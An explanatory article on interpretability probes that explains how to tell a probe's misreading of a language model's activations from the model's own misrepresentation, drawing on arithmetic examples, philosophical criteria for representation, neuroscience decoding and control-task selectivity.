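# Telling a probe's decoding error from a neural network's own misrepresentation

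## What a wrong probe reading can mean

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read some property from a neural network's internal activity, such as the position of the pieces on a game board, the grammatical role of a word or the result of a sum. When a probe's reading is false, the probe may have misread a network whose internal state was correct, or it may have accurately read a network that had the wrong value. A researcher can't tell which happened from the reading alone.

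### Activations, layers and probes

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the numbers it multiplies by, adjusting them over many examples until the output is right often enough. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into small pieces called tokens, and produces a likely next token.

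The network computes in a series of layers. Each layer receives a vector (a list of numbers) for every token position and passes on a new one. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to the vector it received. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a running sum, in which the vector at any layer equals the starting vector for the input plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Information can therefore stay in the vector through many later layers, whether or not any of them use it.

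An activation, written h, is the vector that describes a network's internal state at one layer and one position for one input. In a small language model, h has a couple of thousand entries, and none of them comes with a label such as "hundreds digit". A probe is a second, much simpler model that learns to predict a property of the input from h. To train one, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and pairs each activation with the true value of the property for that input. The network itself stays fixed while the probe learns from these pairs. The probe's accuracy is the share of predictions it gets right on pairs it did not train on. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that this accuracy depends not only on the network and the data used to train it, but also on the probe and its own training data.

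Addition makes a good running example because the right answer is not in dispute. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, sums of two three-digit numbers and stored the activation at the equals sign, the last position before the answer. They focused on the answer's first digit, where the model made most of its mistakes. They selected 800 sums so that the model got about half of them right, and trained a separate probe at each of the model's 26 layers.

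In 347 + 258, the units carry a 1, which brings the tens column to exactly ten and carries another 1, so the answer is 605 and its hundreds digit is 6. A network that drops the last carry will put a 5 there. Large models make such mistakes too. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that two kinds of mistake, borderline carries and misaligning the two numbers, made up 62.9% of GPT-5's addition errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

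### Three values that can come apart

Suppose that the probe outputs 5 for this sum. Three values now need separate names.

The true value, z, is the property's actual value for the input. Here it is 6, by arithmetic. The reading, g(h), is the output of the probe g for the activation h, here 5. The operative value, u, is the value that the rest of the network uses when processing h. If the later layers compute as though the hundreds digit of the sum is 6, then u is 6, regardless of the probe's output.

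*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) divides the network in two at the layer under study. The earlier part turns the input into an activation, and the later part turns the activation into an output. The probe is a side branch that a researcher adds at the division. u depends on the later part of the network, while g(h) depends on the side branch. Ordinary probe training does not require g(h) to match u, because it uses only activations and labels and ignores what the later layers do.

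Both z and g(h) are easy to obtain, but the operative value u is hard to obtain. For the hundreds digit at the last layer, the network's printed answer is a close guide to u. For a quantity that the network never prints, such as the carry, there is no such guide. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) faced this difficulty in *The Shape of Addition*, a study of sums of three ten-digit numbers. Their notation pairs the true digit, carry and column sum each with a second symbol for the value the model uses. They could observe the model's digit directly, but they had to infer its carry. They assumed that the model adds up the column correctly, and concluded that a digit one too low comes from a carry one too low. They also checked the assumption, but their conclusion about the carry is still an inference, as is any other claim about a u that the network does not print.

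The definition of u is similar to one in philosophy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe misrepresentation as a case where an input puts the rest of a network into the state it ordinarily takes for a different input. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) argue that if we can establish only that an activation carries information, we have no basis for calling any error a misrepresentation.

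A decoding error occurs when the probe's reading differs from the operative value, and a misrepresentation occurs when the operative value differs from the true value. One input can involve either fault or both. The table shows the possibilities, using 347 + 258 as an example. The last column gives invented counts for an imaginary test on 1,000 sums.

| Case | True value z | Reading g(h) | Operative value u | Where the fault lies | Invented count |
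|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 6 | 6 | 6 | Nowhere | 850 |
| Decoding error | 6 | 5 | 6 | Probe | 40 |
| Misrepresentation, correctly read | 6 | 5 | 5 | Network | 60 |
| Misrepresentation that the probe misses | 6 | 6 | 5 | Network and probe | 50 |
| All three differ | 6 | 2 | 5 | Network and probe | 0 |
| Absent representation | 6 | Any digit | None | Probe, if anything | 0 |

The missed misrepresentation is the easiest case to overlook because the probe's reading is true. But the reading differs from what the network acts on, so by the definition above the case also contains a decoding error, which happens to give the right answer.

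Probes do sometimes read the correct value when the network answers wrongly. Sun and colleagues trained some of their probes to predict the correct digit, and the better ones passed 90% accuracy in the deep layers, on data where the network was wrong about half the time. Even if all of a probe's mistakes fell on sums that the network also got wrong, the probe would have been right on roughly four fifths of those sums. This accuracy doesn't show whether the value the network used was already false at that layer, or was true there and got lost on the way to the answer.

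A network may also hold an accurate value and use it badly, which is a third kind of fault. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, describe a model that answered YES to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed, although a probe could tell most of the valid conclusions from the invalid ones. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, decoded the correct value on 74% of trials where a model had picked the wrong one. However, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, caution that a probe's success on questions the model got wrong is not enough to show that the output left the information out.

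All three values in the table can differ only if the property has at least three possible values. With a yes-or-no property, a false reading and a false operative value must be the same.

A network is more likely to lack a representation of a property that its task does not require. It can write "605" without determining whether 605 is a multiple of seven, but a probe for that property will always output yes or no. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) built similar test cases from sentences with made-up names, such as a city called Staakess in a place called Marbate. A model has no knowledge for judging these sentences true or false. They found that a probe limited to those two outputs may still output one with high confidence.

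### Why accuracy cannot tell the cases apart

Accuracy compares the probe's reading, g(h), with the true value, z, and ignores u, the value the network represents. In the invented test, the probe is 90% accurate because its reading is true on 900 of the 1,000 sums (850 where all three values agree, and 50 where the network has the wrong value but the probe misses it). Of the 100 false readings, 40 are decoding errors and 60 are correct readings of a wrong value in the network. The network therefore has the wrong value on 110 sums (60 + 50).

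A researcher who blamed the network for every false reading would be wrong in 40 cases out of 100 and would also miss 50 of the network's 110 errors. A researcher who always blamed the probe would be wrong in 60 cases out of 100.

Other networks could produce the same score. A network might make no errors while its probe misreads it 100 times, or it might make 100 errors while its probe reads it perfectly. Either probe would be 90% accurate, and the false readings could even fall on the same sums. The two cases couldn't be told apart from the probe's results.

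It might seem that knowing the network's own error rate would settle things. It helps less than one would hope. Leave aside the cases where all three values differ or no operative value exists. The number of true readings is then the number of full agreements plus the missed misrepresentations. The number of true operative values is the full agreements plus the decoding errors. Subtract one from the other and the agreements cancel:

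true readings − true operative values = missed misrepresentations − decoding errors

In the invented test, this is 900 − 890 = 50 − 40 = 10, but 10 − 0 and 110 − 100 fit the same totals equally well. The 100 false readings would all be the network's errors under 10 − 0 and all be decoding errors under 110 − 100. So even a researcher who knew both error rates exactly could not tell whether decoding errors caused all of the probe's false readings or none of them. Settling this would require comparing g(h) with u on each input, which requires independent evidence about u.

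### How a probe can be at fault

A probe may have too little capacity, meaning it can't learn a complicated enough mapping from activations to labels. One probe that Sun and colleagues tried computes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and rounds it to the nearest whole number. It did badly at every layer. On the same activations, three other probes reached about 92% in the last few layers when predicting the digit that the network was about to output.

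One of the three probes was hardly more complicated. It kept a separate total for each of the ten digits and picked the largest. Another read the digit as an angle, because the activations for different digits lie roughly in a circle in the deeper layers, and a single scale from 0 to 9 does not fit a circle well. The activations contained the digit, and the rounding probe failed because of how it decoded them.

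A probe with too much capacity has the opposite problem, because its readings may be true for reasons unrelated to the network's value. It may memorise its training examples, which researchers check for with randomly labelled control tasks. Or it may find the two numbers in the activation and add them itself. Its readings would then match z even when the network had added wrongly, so the probe would miss the network's misrepresentations. Li and colleagues restrict probes to simple functions for a related reason. If it takes a very complicated function to extract the value, that function's success reveals little about the network.

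Sun and colleagues looked into whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. At layer 5, their probes could recover the individual digits of the two numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy, but the probes for the sum did well only much deeper in the network. If the sum probes had been adding the digits, they should have done well at layer 5 too. This is decent evidence that they weren't, though Sun and colleagues don't claim that the probes find a clean copy of the right answer. They think it more plausible that the probes refine partial, noisy information about it.

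A probe's training data can also cause decoding errors. Suppose that few of the training sums carry into the hundreds column. Adding the two leading digits would then give the right label nearly every time, and the probe could learn that shortcut. For 347 + 258, it would read 3 + 2 = 5 instead of 6. A network that had dropped the carry would also get 5, so the probe's decoding error would look like an arithmetic mistake by the network.

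Labels raise a subtler problem, because the usual label is z but the researcher wants to know u. In the invented test the two coincide on 890 of 1,000 sums, and on those sums the labels don't favour either one. Only experiments can show which one the probe learns to decode, and published papers differ on the answer. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that true labels push a probe towards the researchers' view of the world. In their example, a false sentence places the city of Bissau in Congo. The label can be checked on a map, but Bissau may not have appeared in the model's training data. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes trained on true and false statements may instead decode the model's own judgement, which can be wrong.

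A probe's score is ambiguous too, not just its classification. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad note that a score of 0.5 could come from an uncertain model or from a probe that cannot separate the cases, and that without calibration we cannot tell which.

Finally, the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token position. In Gemma 2 2B, the activations show a clear grouping by hundreds digit at layer 25 but not at layer 15, so a probe at layer 15 would misread sums that the network later gets right. Most probes for truth read the last token of a sentence, often the full stop, on the assumption that the network has carried the relevant signal that far. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad consider this assumption a mistake, and their own probe searches across the tokens.

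Each kind of evidence in the following sections bears on a different part of this picture. Philosophical criteria for representation address when a network has an operative value u at all, and when a difference between u and z counts as the network's error. Control tasks test whether the accuracy of the reading g(h) comes from the activation or from the probe's capacity to memorise. Changing the probe's form, labels or layer can show whether g(h) follows z or u on inputs where the two differ. The network's answers are indirect evidence about u, because more computation lies between the activation and the answer. Interventions on the activation test the link between g(h) and u most directly. Removing the information that the probe reads tests whether later layers depend on it, and replacing the value tests whether they act on the new one.

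## When an error counts as the network's own

A false value can be the network's own error only if the network has a value for the property. Philosophers have long debated what gives an internal state of a brain or machine a meaning, and so makes it possible for that state to be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turned conditions that many of them accept into tests that a researcher could, at least roughly, run on a language model.

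### Harding's three criteria

One of her examples is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Suppose researchers train it further to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One possible explanation is that BERT mistook the noun "waltzes" for a verb. To check this, we need to know what would count as BERT taking a word for a verb.

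Harding proposes three criteria for saying that the activations at some point in a network represent a property Z, such as a word's part of speech:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about Z.
- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, in principle, have Z wrong for some input.

She regards them as building blocks for a theory, not a strict definition. The third is on the list because people want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes.

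Information is the easiest to test. The entropy of a variable, H, measures how uncertain its value is, in bits. The information that activations carry about Z is the amount by which knowing the activation reduces that uncertainty:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Nobody can compute the last term, H(Z | h), directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. If the probe outputs probabilities, researchers can calculate its average loss, a penalty for giving the true label a low probability. The expected loss can't be lower than H(Z | h). With ten equally common digits, H(Z) is about 3.3 bits, so if a probe's expected loss is 0.5 bits, the activations carry at least 2.8 bits about the digit. Harding therefore counts activations as carrying information about Z if researchers can find a successful probe, meaning one whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold.

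This measure applies to a whole set of activations, one for each input in the task. It doesn't work for the single activation that BERT produced for the waltzes sentence, because a quantity that never varies can't reduce uncertainty. Harding concludes that a single activation carries information only relative to a decoder. A successful probe is such a decoder. She measures how much information the probe finds in the activation as −H(g(h)), the negative entropy of the probe's output. This is lowest when the probe spreads its probability evenly over all the labels and highest when it puts all of it on one.

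The label a probe decodes with certainty doesn't have to be correct. For 347 + 258, a probe that assigns all its probability to 5 finds as much information in the activation as one that assigns it all to 6. An activation can therefore be both informative and wrong.

### Probes as stand-ins for the later layers

Whether an error counts as the network's own depends on how the rest of the network decodes the representation. Nobody knows how the later layers decode part of speech. They process many properties of the sentence at once, rather than first identifying "waltzes" as a noun and then passing this on as a separate result.

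Harding gets around this by using probes as stand-ins for the later layers. She calls suitable probes plausible proxies. A plausible proxy must be limited to what the later layers could compute, so if they could compute only weighted sums, a more complicated probe would not qualify. Among equally successful probes, she favours the simplest. Her tests use only plausible proxies that also successfully predict the true label. She leaves the full list of requirements as an open problem.

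To test for use, researchers edit the activation so that every successful proxy becomes less certain about Z, while the readings of other properties stay roughly the same. If the network's output gets worse, the network was using the information. The other readings need to stay stable because a change in another property could also make the output worse, as another of Harding's examples shows. Given "The man with the children ... at us", BERT correctly ranks "waves" above "wave" for the gap. Suppose it stops doing so after an edit removes the information about which nouns are singular. BERT may have been using that information, or the edit may have scrambled the grammatical structure of the sentence, so that BERT no longer matched the verb to the right noun.

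The test for misrepresentation uses a different edit, which Harding calls a "correct" intervention. She says that the later layers interpret an activation as having a certain value of Z exactly when every successful proxy decodes that value from it. A "correct" intervention moves the values that all these proxies decode closer to the truth and leaves the decoded values of other properties roughly unchanged. The activation misrepresents Z if and only if this intervention improves the network's output.

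Harding measures closeness to the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. When the true label is certain, her condition requires only that every proxy give the true label a higher probability after the edit than before.

In the waltzes case, the true label is "noun". Suppose three proxies give it probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and researchers edit the activation until the probabilities are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. They check that other readings haven't changed, for example that "danced" is still read as a verb, and then run the remaining layers. If BERT now gives a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the activation misrepresented "waltzes". If that probability doesn't change, a misrepresentation at that layer doesn't explain the error. The proxies may have misread an activation that the later layers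 already treated as a noun, or BERT may have given the sentence a low probability of being grammatical for some other reason.

Editing an activation this precisely is hard. One common method is to copy in the activation from another input, but this relies on that activation having the right value.

Harding also distinguishes misrepresenting a property from not representing it at all. If BERT's activations carry no information about part of speech across sentences, then BERT doesn't represent part of speech, so it can't misrepresent the part of speech of "waltzes". In a misrepresentation, the activations carry that information in general, but the later layers use this particular activation as a sign of the wrong part of speech.

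In practice, deciding whether an error is the network's own depends largely on the Use criterion. A powerful probe could use the digits of the sum to compute whether 605 is a multiple of seven, so the activations would pass the test for information even if nothing in the network used the answer.

### Where the test can go wrong

Because Harding's tests use only proxies that succeed at predicting the truth, they depend on the network being mostly accurate. With a less accurate network, they can exclude a perfect probe, meaning one that always reads the value the network acts on. In the earlier invented test on 1,000 sums, the network had the right hundreds digit on 890, so a perfect probe would be 89% accurate. A 90% threshold for success would exclude it but admit the flawed probe, which was 90% accurate.

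The gap can be much wider. Sun and colleagues chose a set of sums, about half of which Gemma 2 2B got wrong, so a probe that perfectly tracked the digit behind each of the model's answers would be right only about half the time. And if a network is wrong in a consistent way, a probe may learn to translate the network's wrong values into true labels. Such a probe would look like an excellent proxy even though the later layers never make that translation.

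Researchers also can't check every plausible proxy, and missing one can lead them to the wrong conclusion. If the edit doesn't reach the value in the form that later layers use, the output won't improve, and researchers will wrongly conclude that the error wasn't the network's own. The output may also improve because the edit disturbed some other property, in which case they will wrongly attribute the error to the network.

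Harding proposes training several successful probes and treating them as a sample of all the plausible ones. This takes little extra compute, because the network doesn't have to process the inputs again for each new probe. For the other properties, she suggests checking those that feature in some plausible explanation of the network's behaviour, and keeping the edit small. On her account, whether a network represents a property is a matter of degree, and the threshold depends on what one is trying to explain. She thinks this is a virtue. If two properties are so closely correlated that no edit can separate them, she accepts that there may be no fact about which one the activations represent.

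Sampling more probes helps less when they all share the same limitation. If the later layers decode the property nonlinearly, ten linear probes that agree are hardly better evidence than one.

Read literally, the definition also includes cases that aren't errors. Suppose the proxies already give the correct digit, 6, a probability of 0.9. An edit that raises this to 0.99 might improve the output slightly, and the activation would then count as misrepresenting the digit even though the proxies already favoured 6. A researcher who wants to count errors should also require that the proxies favoured a wrong label before the edit.

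Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects to linking misrepresentation with failure. Someone with an accurate map of Toronto who lines it up with the compass the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver whose map is correct only for the highways will do fine as long as she stays on them. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation don't explain success and failure on their own, and leaves misrepresentation out of the conditions for representation.

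The first example is only a minor problem for Harding's test. The map is already accurate, so there is nothing to correct, and the map would not be at fault under the test. The second is more serious, because correcting the side streets would not improve a trip along the highways. Harding could reply that her criteria apply to one task at a time, and that for highway driving there is nothing wrong with the map. Yetman anticipates this reply and thinks it gives up too much, because having a map of Toronto should help explain trips between any two points in the city.

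The same thing can happen with a network. If a network is asked whether 347 + 258 is more than 400, it will still answer correctly when it acts on a hundreds digit of 5 instead of 6. Correcting the digit doesn't improve the answer, so by Harding's definition there is no misrepresentation on this task, although the operative value is false. To detect the error, researchers need a task whose answer depends on the digit.

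### Almost following an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues analyze misrepresentation in terms of whole algorithms. They say a network implements an algorithm if researchers can match its internal states with the algorithm's variables so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. They call this relation causal abstraction.

Their example is a task that psychologists have given to children and animals. The child sees two pairs of pictures, perhaps two shapes and two faces. The right answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does, and no otherwise. A simple algorithm can solve this by checking whether the shapes match, checking whether the faces match, and comparing the two results.

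Suppose a network follows this algorithm except on one pair of faces. The faces differ, but they put the rest of the network into the state it normally enters when two faces are the same, and it gives the wrong answer. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the faces as the same, and that this helps explain the wrong answer.

Geiger and colleagues see a difficulty with their own account. One can write a second algorithm that is identical to the first, except that it counts this one pair of faces as the same. The network implements the second algorithm perfectly, so its internal state is correct by that algorithm's standard. Any error can be removed this way, by writing it into the algorithm. Calling something a misrepresentation therefore means preferring an algorithm that fits the network less well.

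They give two main reasons for that preference. First, the larger system around the network may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, which would make the simple algorithm a kind of ideal that the network moves towards. Second, the simple algorithm may predict more. If we think a child has learned to compare two relations, we can predict how she will do on new pictures, such as arrows pointing up and down, and adding an exception for one pair of faces doesn't improve those predictions.

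Some evidence supports the value of such predictions. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues, who used linear mappings to locate an algorithm's variables inside language models. Locating these variables helped predict how well the models would do on variants of a task, such as checking whether a price lies between two numbers when the currency changes.

The strength of these reasons depends on the kind of error. When mistakes are scattered, the simple algorithm is clearly the better guide, because a list of past exceptions is little help in predicting the next one. Consistent mistakes are harder to judge. Suppose a network drops the carry whenever a column comes to exactly ten, as the tens column does in 347 + 258. The correct rule is to carry when a column comes to ten or more. The rule "carry when a column comes to more than ten" is just as simple, fits the network perfectly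 and predicts its answers better, so neither simplicity nor prediction favours the correct rule.

That leaves correction as a possible source of the standard for error. During training, a network's mistakes lead to changes that make those mistakes less likely, so it has a standard to fall short of. After training stops, the standard has to come from that history or from the people who use the network. Harding has less trouble with this because she first fixes the task and a measure of how good each output is. If the task is addition, 505 is a bad answer to 347 + 258 no matter how well some other rule describes the network. But then researchers can call an error the network's own only relative to a task they have chosen.

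### Which mappings to allow

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend distinguishing the vehicle of a representation, such as an activation, from its content, such as "the hundreds digit is 6". They contrast Harding's information-based approach with theories in which a vehicle represents something by sharing its structure, as a road map shares the layout of the roads.

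Neuroscientists often find shared structure of this kind. For example, Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, notes that the layout of the brain area that responds to touch preserves some of the layout of the body. Place cells fire when an animal is in a particular location, but neighbouring cells don't necessarily respond to neighbouring locations, so the match appears only if one ignores where the cells sit and looks at when they fire.

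If representing something means sharing its structure, then misrepresenting it means distorting that structure. But whether the structure is distorted depends on how it is matched to the thing represented, and for a neural network the probe provides that match. For example, Gemma 2 2B's circle of digits comes out distorted when a probe reads it on a straight scale but in order when a probe reads angles, although the network is the same. Poldrack similarly argues that no single similarity space is the correct one for comparing patterns of brain activity.

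Li and colleagues express the match as an equation. Write w for a situation in the world and φ for the function that picks out the aspect of interest, such as the sum of two numbers. The network contains a model of that aspect if

φ(w) = g(h)

for the activation h that w produces. The left side is the true value and the right side is the probe's reading. If g could be any function at all, the definition would be empty, since one could take any g and define φ as whatever g outputs. Li and colleagues therefore require both functions to come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. For g this often means linear functions, and for φ it may mean functions that a person can describe in understandable terms.

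They require the equation to hold only approximately, because real networks make mistakes, and how closely it must hold depends on the context. When it fails for one input, the equation alone doesn't show whether g or h is to blame. Their condition for a causal world model is more useful here. It requires some aspect of the network's output to follow from the probe's reading by a fixed rule. When the reading is false, an output that the rule predicts from the false reading suggests a misrepresentation, while one that it predicts from the true value suggests a decoding error. A single match could be a coincidence, so this works better over many inputs.

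The set of permitted mappings can be too broad. Geiger and colleagues discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues (2025) showing that, under a few mild assumptions, if any mapping is allowed, every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for that task. Researchers could then find support for whatever intermediate values they liked, and there would be no fact about whether the network had the carry wrong. Such mappings are very complicated. Sutter and colleagues proved that they exist but found them strikingly difficult to construct in practice.

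The choice can also be too strict. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a vector whose direction encoded which symbol it was and whose size encoded the symbol's position in the sequence. A linear probe could easily misread a state that stores information this way. It would be a mistake to count those misreadings as the network's errors, because the network can use the state to repeat the sequence.

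The three accounts restrict mappings for different reasons. Li and colleagues want to rule out trivial matches, and Geiger and colleagues want explanations that carry over to new inputs. Harding restricts probes to what the later layers could plausibly compute. Her restriction seems the most relevant for separating decoding errors from misrepresentations, because the later layers determine the operative value. Simplicity is a less direct guide, because a simple probe can read something that the later layers ignore, and the later layers may do something complicated.

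### What a decoder finds and what the brain uses

Neuroscientists have also met this problem. They often record brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue called voxels. They then train a classifier, the equivalent of a probe, to tell from the recordings what a person was looking at. If it succeeds, many conclude that the recorded brain area represents the information the classifier used. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption the "decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false.

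The case for the dictum starts from the idea that if the brain stores information in a code, there must be some way to decode it. On many theories, neurons decode it with something like a weighted sum of the activity they receive. A linear classifier also computes a weighted sum, so a neuron further along should be able to decode whatever the classifier can. Neuroscientists don't extend this argument to more powerful nonlinear classifiers, because those can extract information that the brain could not.

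Ritchie and colleagues reply that linear classifiers, too, are "informationally greedy": they will use any difference between the recordings that helps, whether or not the brain uses it. For example, the primary visual cortex (V1) contains columns of cells that respond to lines at particular angles, and classifiers can tell from fMRI which angle a person is viewing. But a typical voxel is more than two millimetres across, much too coarse to pick out individual columns. The classifier may be using slight unevenness in how the voxels sample the columns, large-scale biases across V1, or activity from the edges of the image. Researchers still don't know what it uses, even though they know what V1 represents here.

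A classifier can even decode a feature more accurately from a brain area where fewer cells respond to it. Most cells in V5/MT respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in one fMRI experiment, classifiers identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT. Decoding can also fail where the information is present. In macaque monkeys, recordings from single neurons show that certain areas strongly represent the identity of a face, but researchers could not decode identity from fMRI in the same areas. Someone who took the classifier's errors for the monkey's own would have been wrong.

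Defenders of decoding can point to evidence linking it to behaviour. In one experiment, people had to tell shapes apart while researchers decoded the shape's category from two parts of the visual system. Decoding from one part worked whether or not the person answered correctly, but decoding from the other, the lateral occipital complex, worked only on correct trials. This suggests that people's answers depended on the lateral occipital complex. Ritchie and colleagues accept that such evidence is valuable but don't think it is enough, because an area may carry information that correlates with what the brain uses without the brain ever using the information in that area.

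Another reply defines representation partly by how the information is used. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) hold that a pattern of activity represents something if its function is to convey that information to later brain regions, which use it to produce successful behaviour. This is close to Harding's second criterion, and it avoids the objection by accepting its main point, that successful decoding alone does not establish representation.

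Poldrack also defends neuroscientists' claims about representation, and describes a method that helps with one part of the problem. An encoding model predicts brain activity from many features at once, and so estimates what each feature contributes beyond the others. Researchers used one to separate the effects of sights, movements and rewards on dopamine neurons in mice moving through a virtual maze. But the method can only separate features that researchers thought to include.

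A decoder and a brain may encode the same quantity differently. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* demonstrates this with a simulation that decoded the binary form of numbers from features of their decimal form. An error that looks small in one scheme may be a large change in the other. For example, seven and eight are neighbours in decimal, but their four-digit binary forms, 0111 and 1000, differ in every digit.

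Some of these difficulties are much smaller in artificial networks. Researchers can record every entry of an activation exactly, so they have no equivalent of the coarse voxel, and they can edit the activation to see the effect. The problem of greedy classifiers remains. Li and colleagues describe a simple case where an activation has two parts, and a probe can read a model of the world from the first while the later layers use only the second. Suppose the first part holds a 5 for the hundreds digit of 347 + 258 and the second holds a 6. The probe correctly reads the 5 from the first part, but this is still a decoding error, because the network computes its answer from the 6 and changing the first part would have no effect on that answer.

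## Control tasks, selectivity and the probe's capacity

Researchers have mostly worried that a probe has too much capacity, and they often check for this by testing the probe on random labels. The conclusions this test can support depend on the components of the probe's loss, the quantity that training reduces.

### What a probe's loss is made of

This is the same loss that Harding uses to decide which probes are successful. Researchers choose a family of probes, such as all linear ones, and training searches that family for a probe with a low average loss. Write L(g) for the expected loss of the trained probe g on new inputs, and g* for the best probe in the family. Then

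L(g) = H(Z | h) + [L(g*) − H(Z | h)] + [L(g) − L(g*)]

The first term, H(Z | h), is the uncertainty about Z that remains given the activation. The first bracket is the family gap, the extra loss of the family's best probe compared with an ideal decoder. The second bracket is the training gap, the trained probe's extra loss compared with that best probe, which usually arises because the training data are finite. The equation holds by cancellation. None of the three terms can be negative, so a low loss means that all of them are low.

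*Entropy, concentration, and learning* (2024) calls the family gap approximation error and the training gap estimation error. More expressive models reduce the family gap, and more data reduces the training gap. *Conditional probing* (2021) describes probe training as an approximation of L(g*), and *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) notes that the choice of probe architecture defines the family.

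A researcher sees only the total loss. If a probe for the hundreds digit has a loss of 0.8 bits, that could be 0.1 bits of remaining uncertainty, a family gap of 0.5 and a training gap of 0.2, or it could all be remaining uncertainty. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) uses probe loss to estimate the remaining uncertainty, but only on the condition that training converges and the probe family is a good one.

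None of these quantities is the network's rate of misrepresentation, because none involves the operative value u. The two gaps describe how well a probe decodes true labels, and they can be large even if the network never makes a mistake.

If the remaining uncertainty about the true value, H(Z | h), is above zero, the network must sometimes have the wrong value or no value at all. This is because if the later layers always took the correct value from h, knowing h would settle the true value and the uncertainty would be zero. But researchers can't establish that it is above zero from a probe's loss, which only gives an upper bound. Zero uncertainty also doesn't show that the network has the correct value. If a network drops the carry in 347 + 258 but still has both numbers in its activation, those numbers determine the correct digit, so the remaining uncertainty is zero even though the network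 is wrong.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, prove a general version of this point. They assume that BERT never produces the same activation for two different sentences, which is very likely given how many vectors are possible. Someone with unlimited computing power could then recover the sentence from the activations, so the activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about the network's activations. By the same reasoning, if every sum produces a different activation, H(Z | h) is zero for any property of the sum, whether the network adds well or badly.

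### Too weak and too strong

A probe that is too weak produces errors that the network does not make. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a network trained on Othello moves. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. Many of the errors in telling black from white therefore probably came from the probes rather than the network.

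A probe that is too strong can hide the network's errors, so it mattered whether the probes Sun and colleagues trained were doing the addition themselves. In the invented test on 1,000 sums, a probe that added correctly would be 100% accurate but miss all 110 of the network's errors.

As the probe's capacity grows, the second fault replaces the first, and accuracy may rise throughout. A researcher who picks the most accurate probe therefore can't tell from accuracy alone when the probe stops reading the network's value and starts computing its own.

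### Random labels for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. For example, "dog" might be tagged as an adverb in every sentence.

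They drew the random tags in roughly the same proportions as the real ones, so that guessing would work about equally well on both tasks. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can get them right only by identifying the word and remembering its tag. For words that weren't in the training data, it can only guess.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that process words in context. They compared a linear probe with a probe that has a hidden layer, a set of intermediate units that let it combine parts of the activation nonlinearly. They also ran both probes on an untrained version of ELMo, which kept the learned vectors for single words but had random weights in the part that processes context.

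| Activations | Probe | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| ELMo, second layer | 1,000 hidden units | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |
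| Untrained context layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| Untrained context layers | 1,000 hidden units | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |

On ELMo's first layer, the linear probe and the probe with 1,000 hidden units were almost equally accurate on real tags. But the larger probe also learned 92.8% of the random tags, so it could have reached much of its accuracy on real tags by recognising words and remembering how people usually tag them, though the result doesn't prove that it did. Even the linear probe, which many researchers regard as simple, learned 71.2% of the random tags, which is a lot of memorising for such a probe.

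Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12 points on the control task. A stronger penalty on large weights or fewer training sentences could also raise selectivity. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a probe during training and was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, did not reliably raise it. With dropout at a typical setting, the larger probe's selectivity fell slightly, to 4.1.

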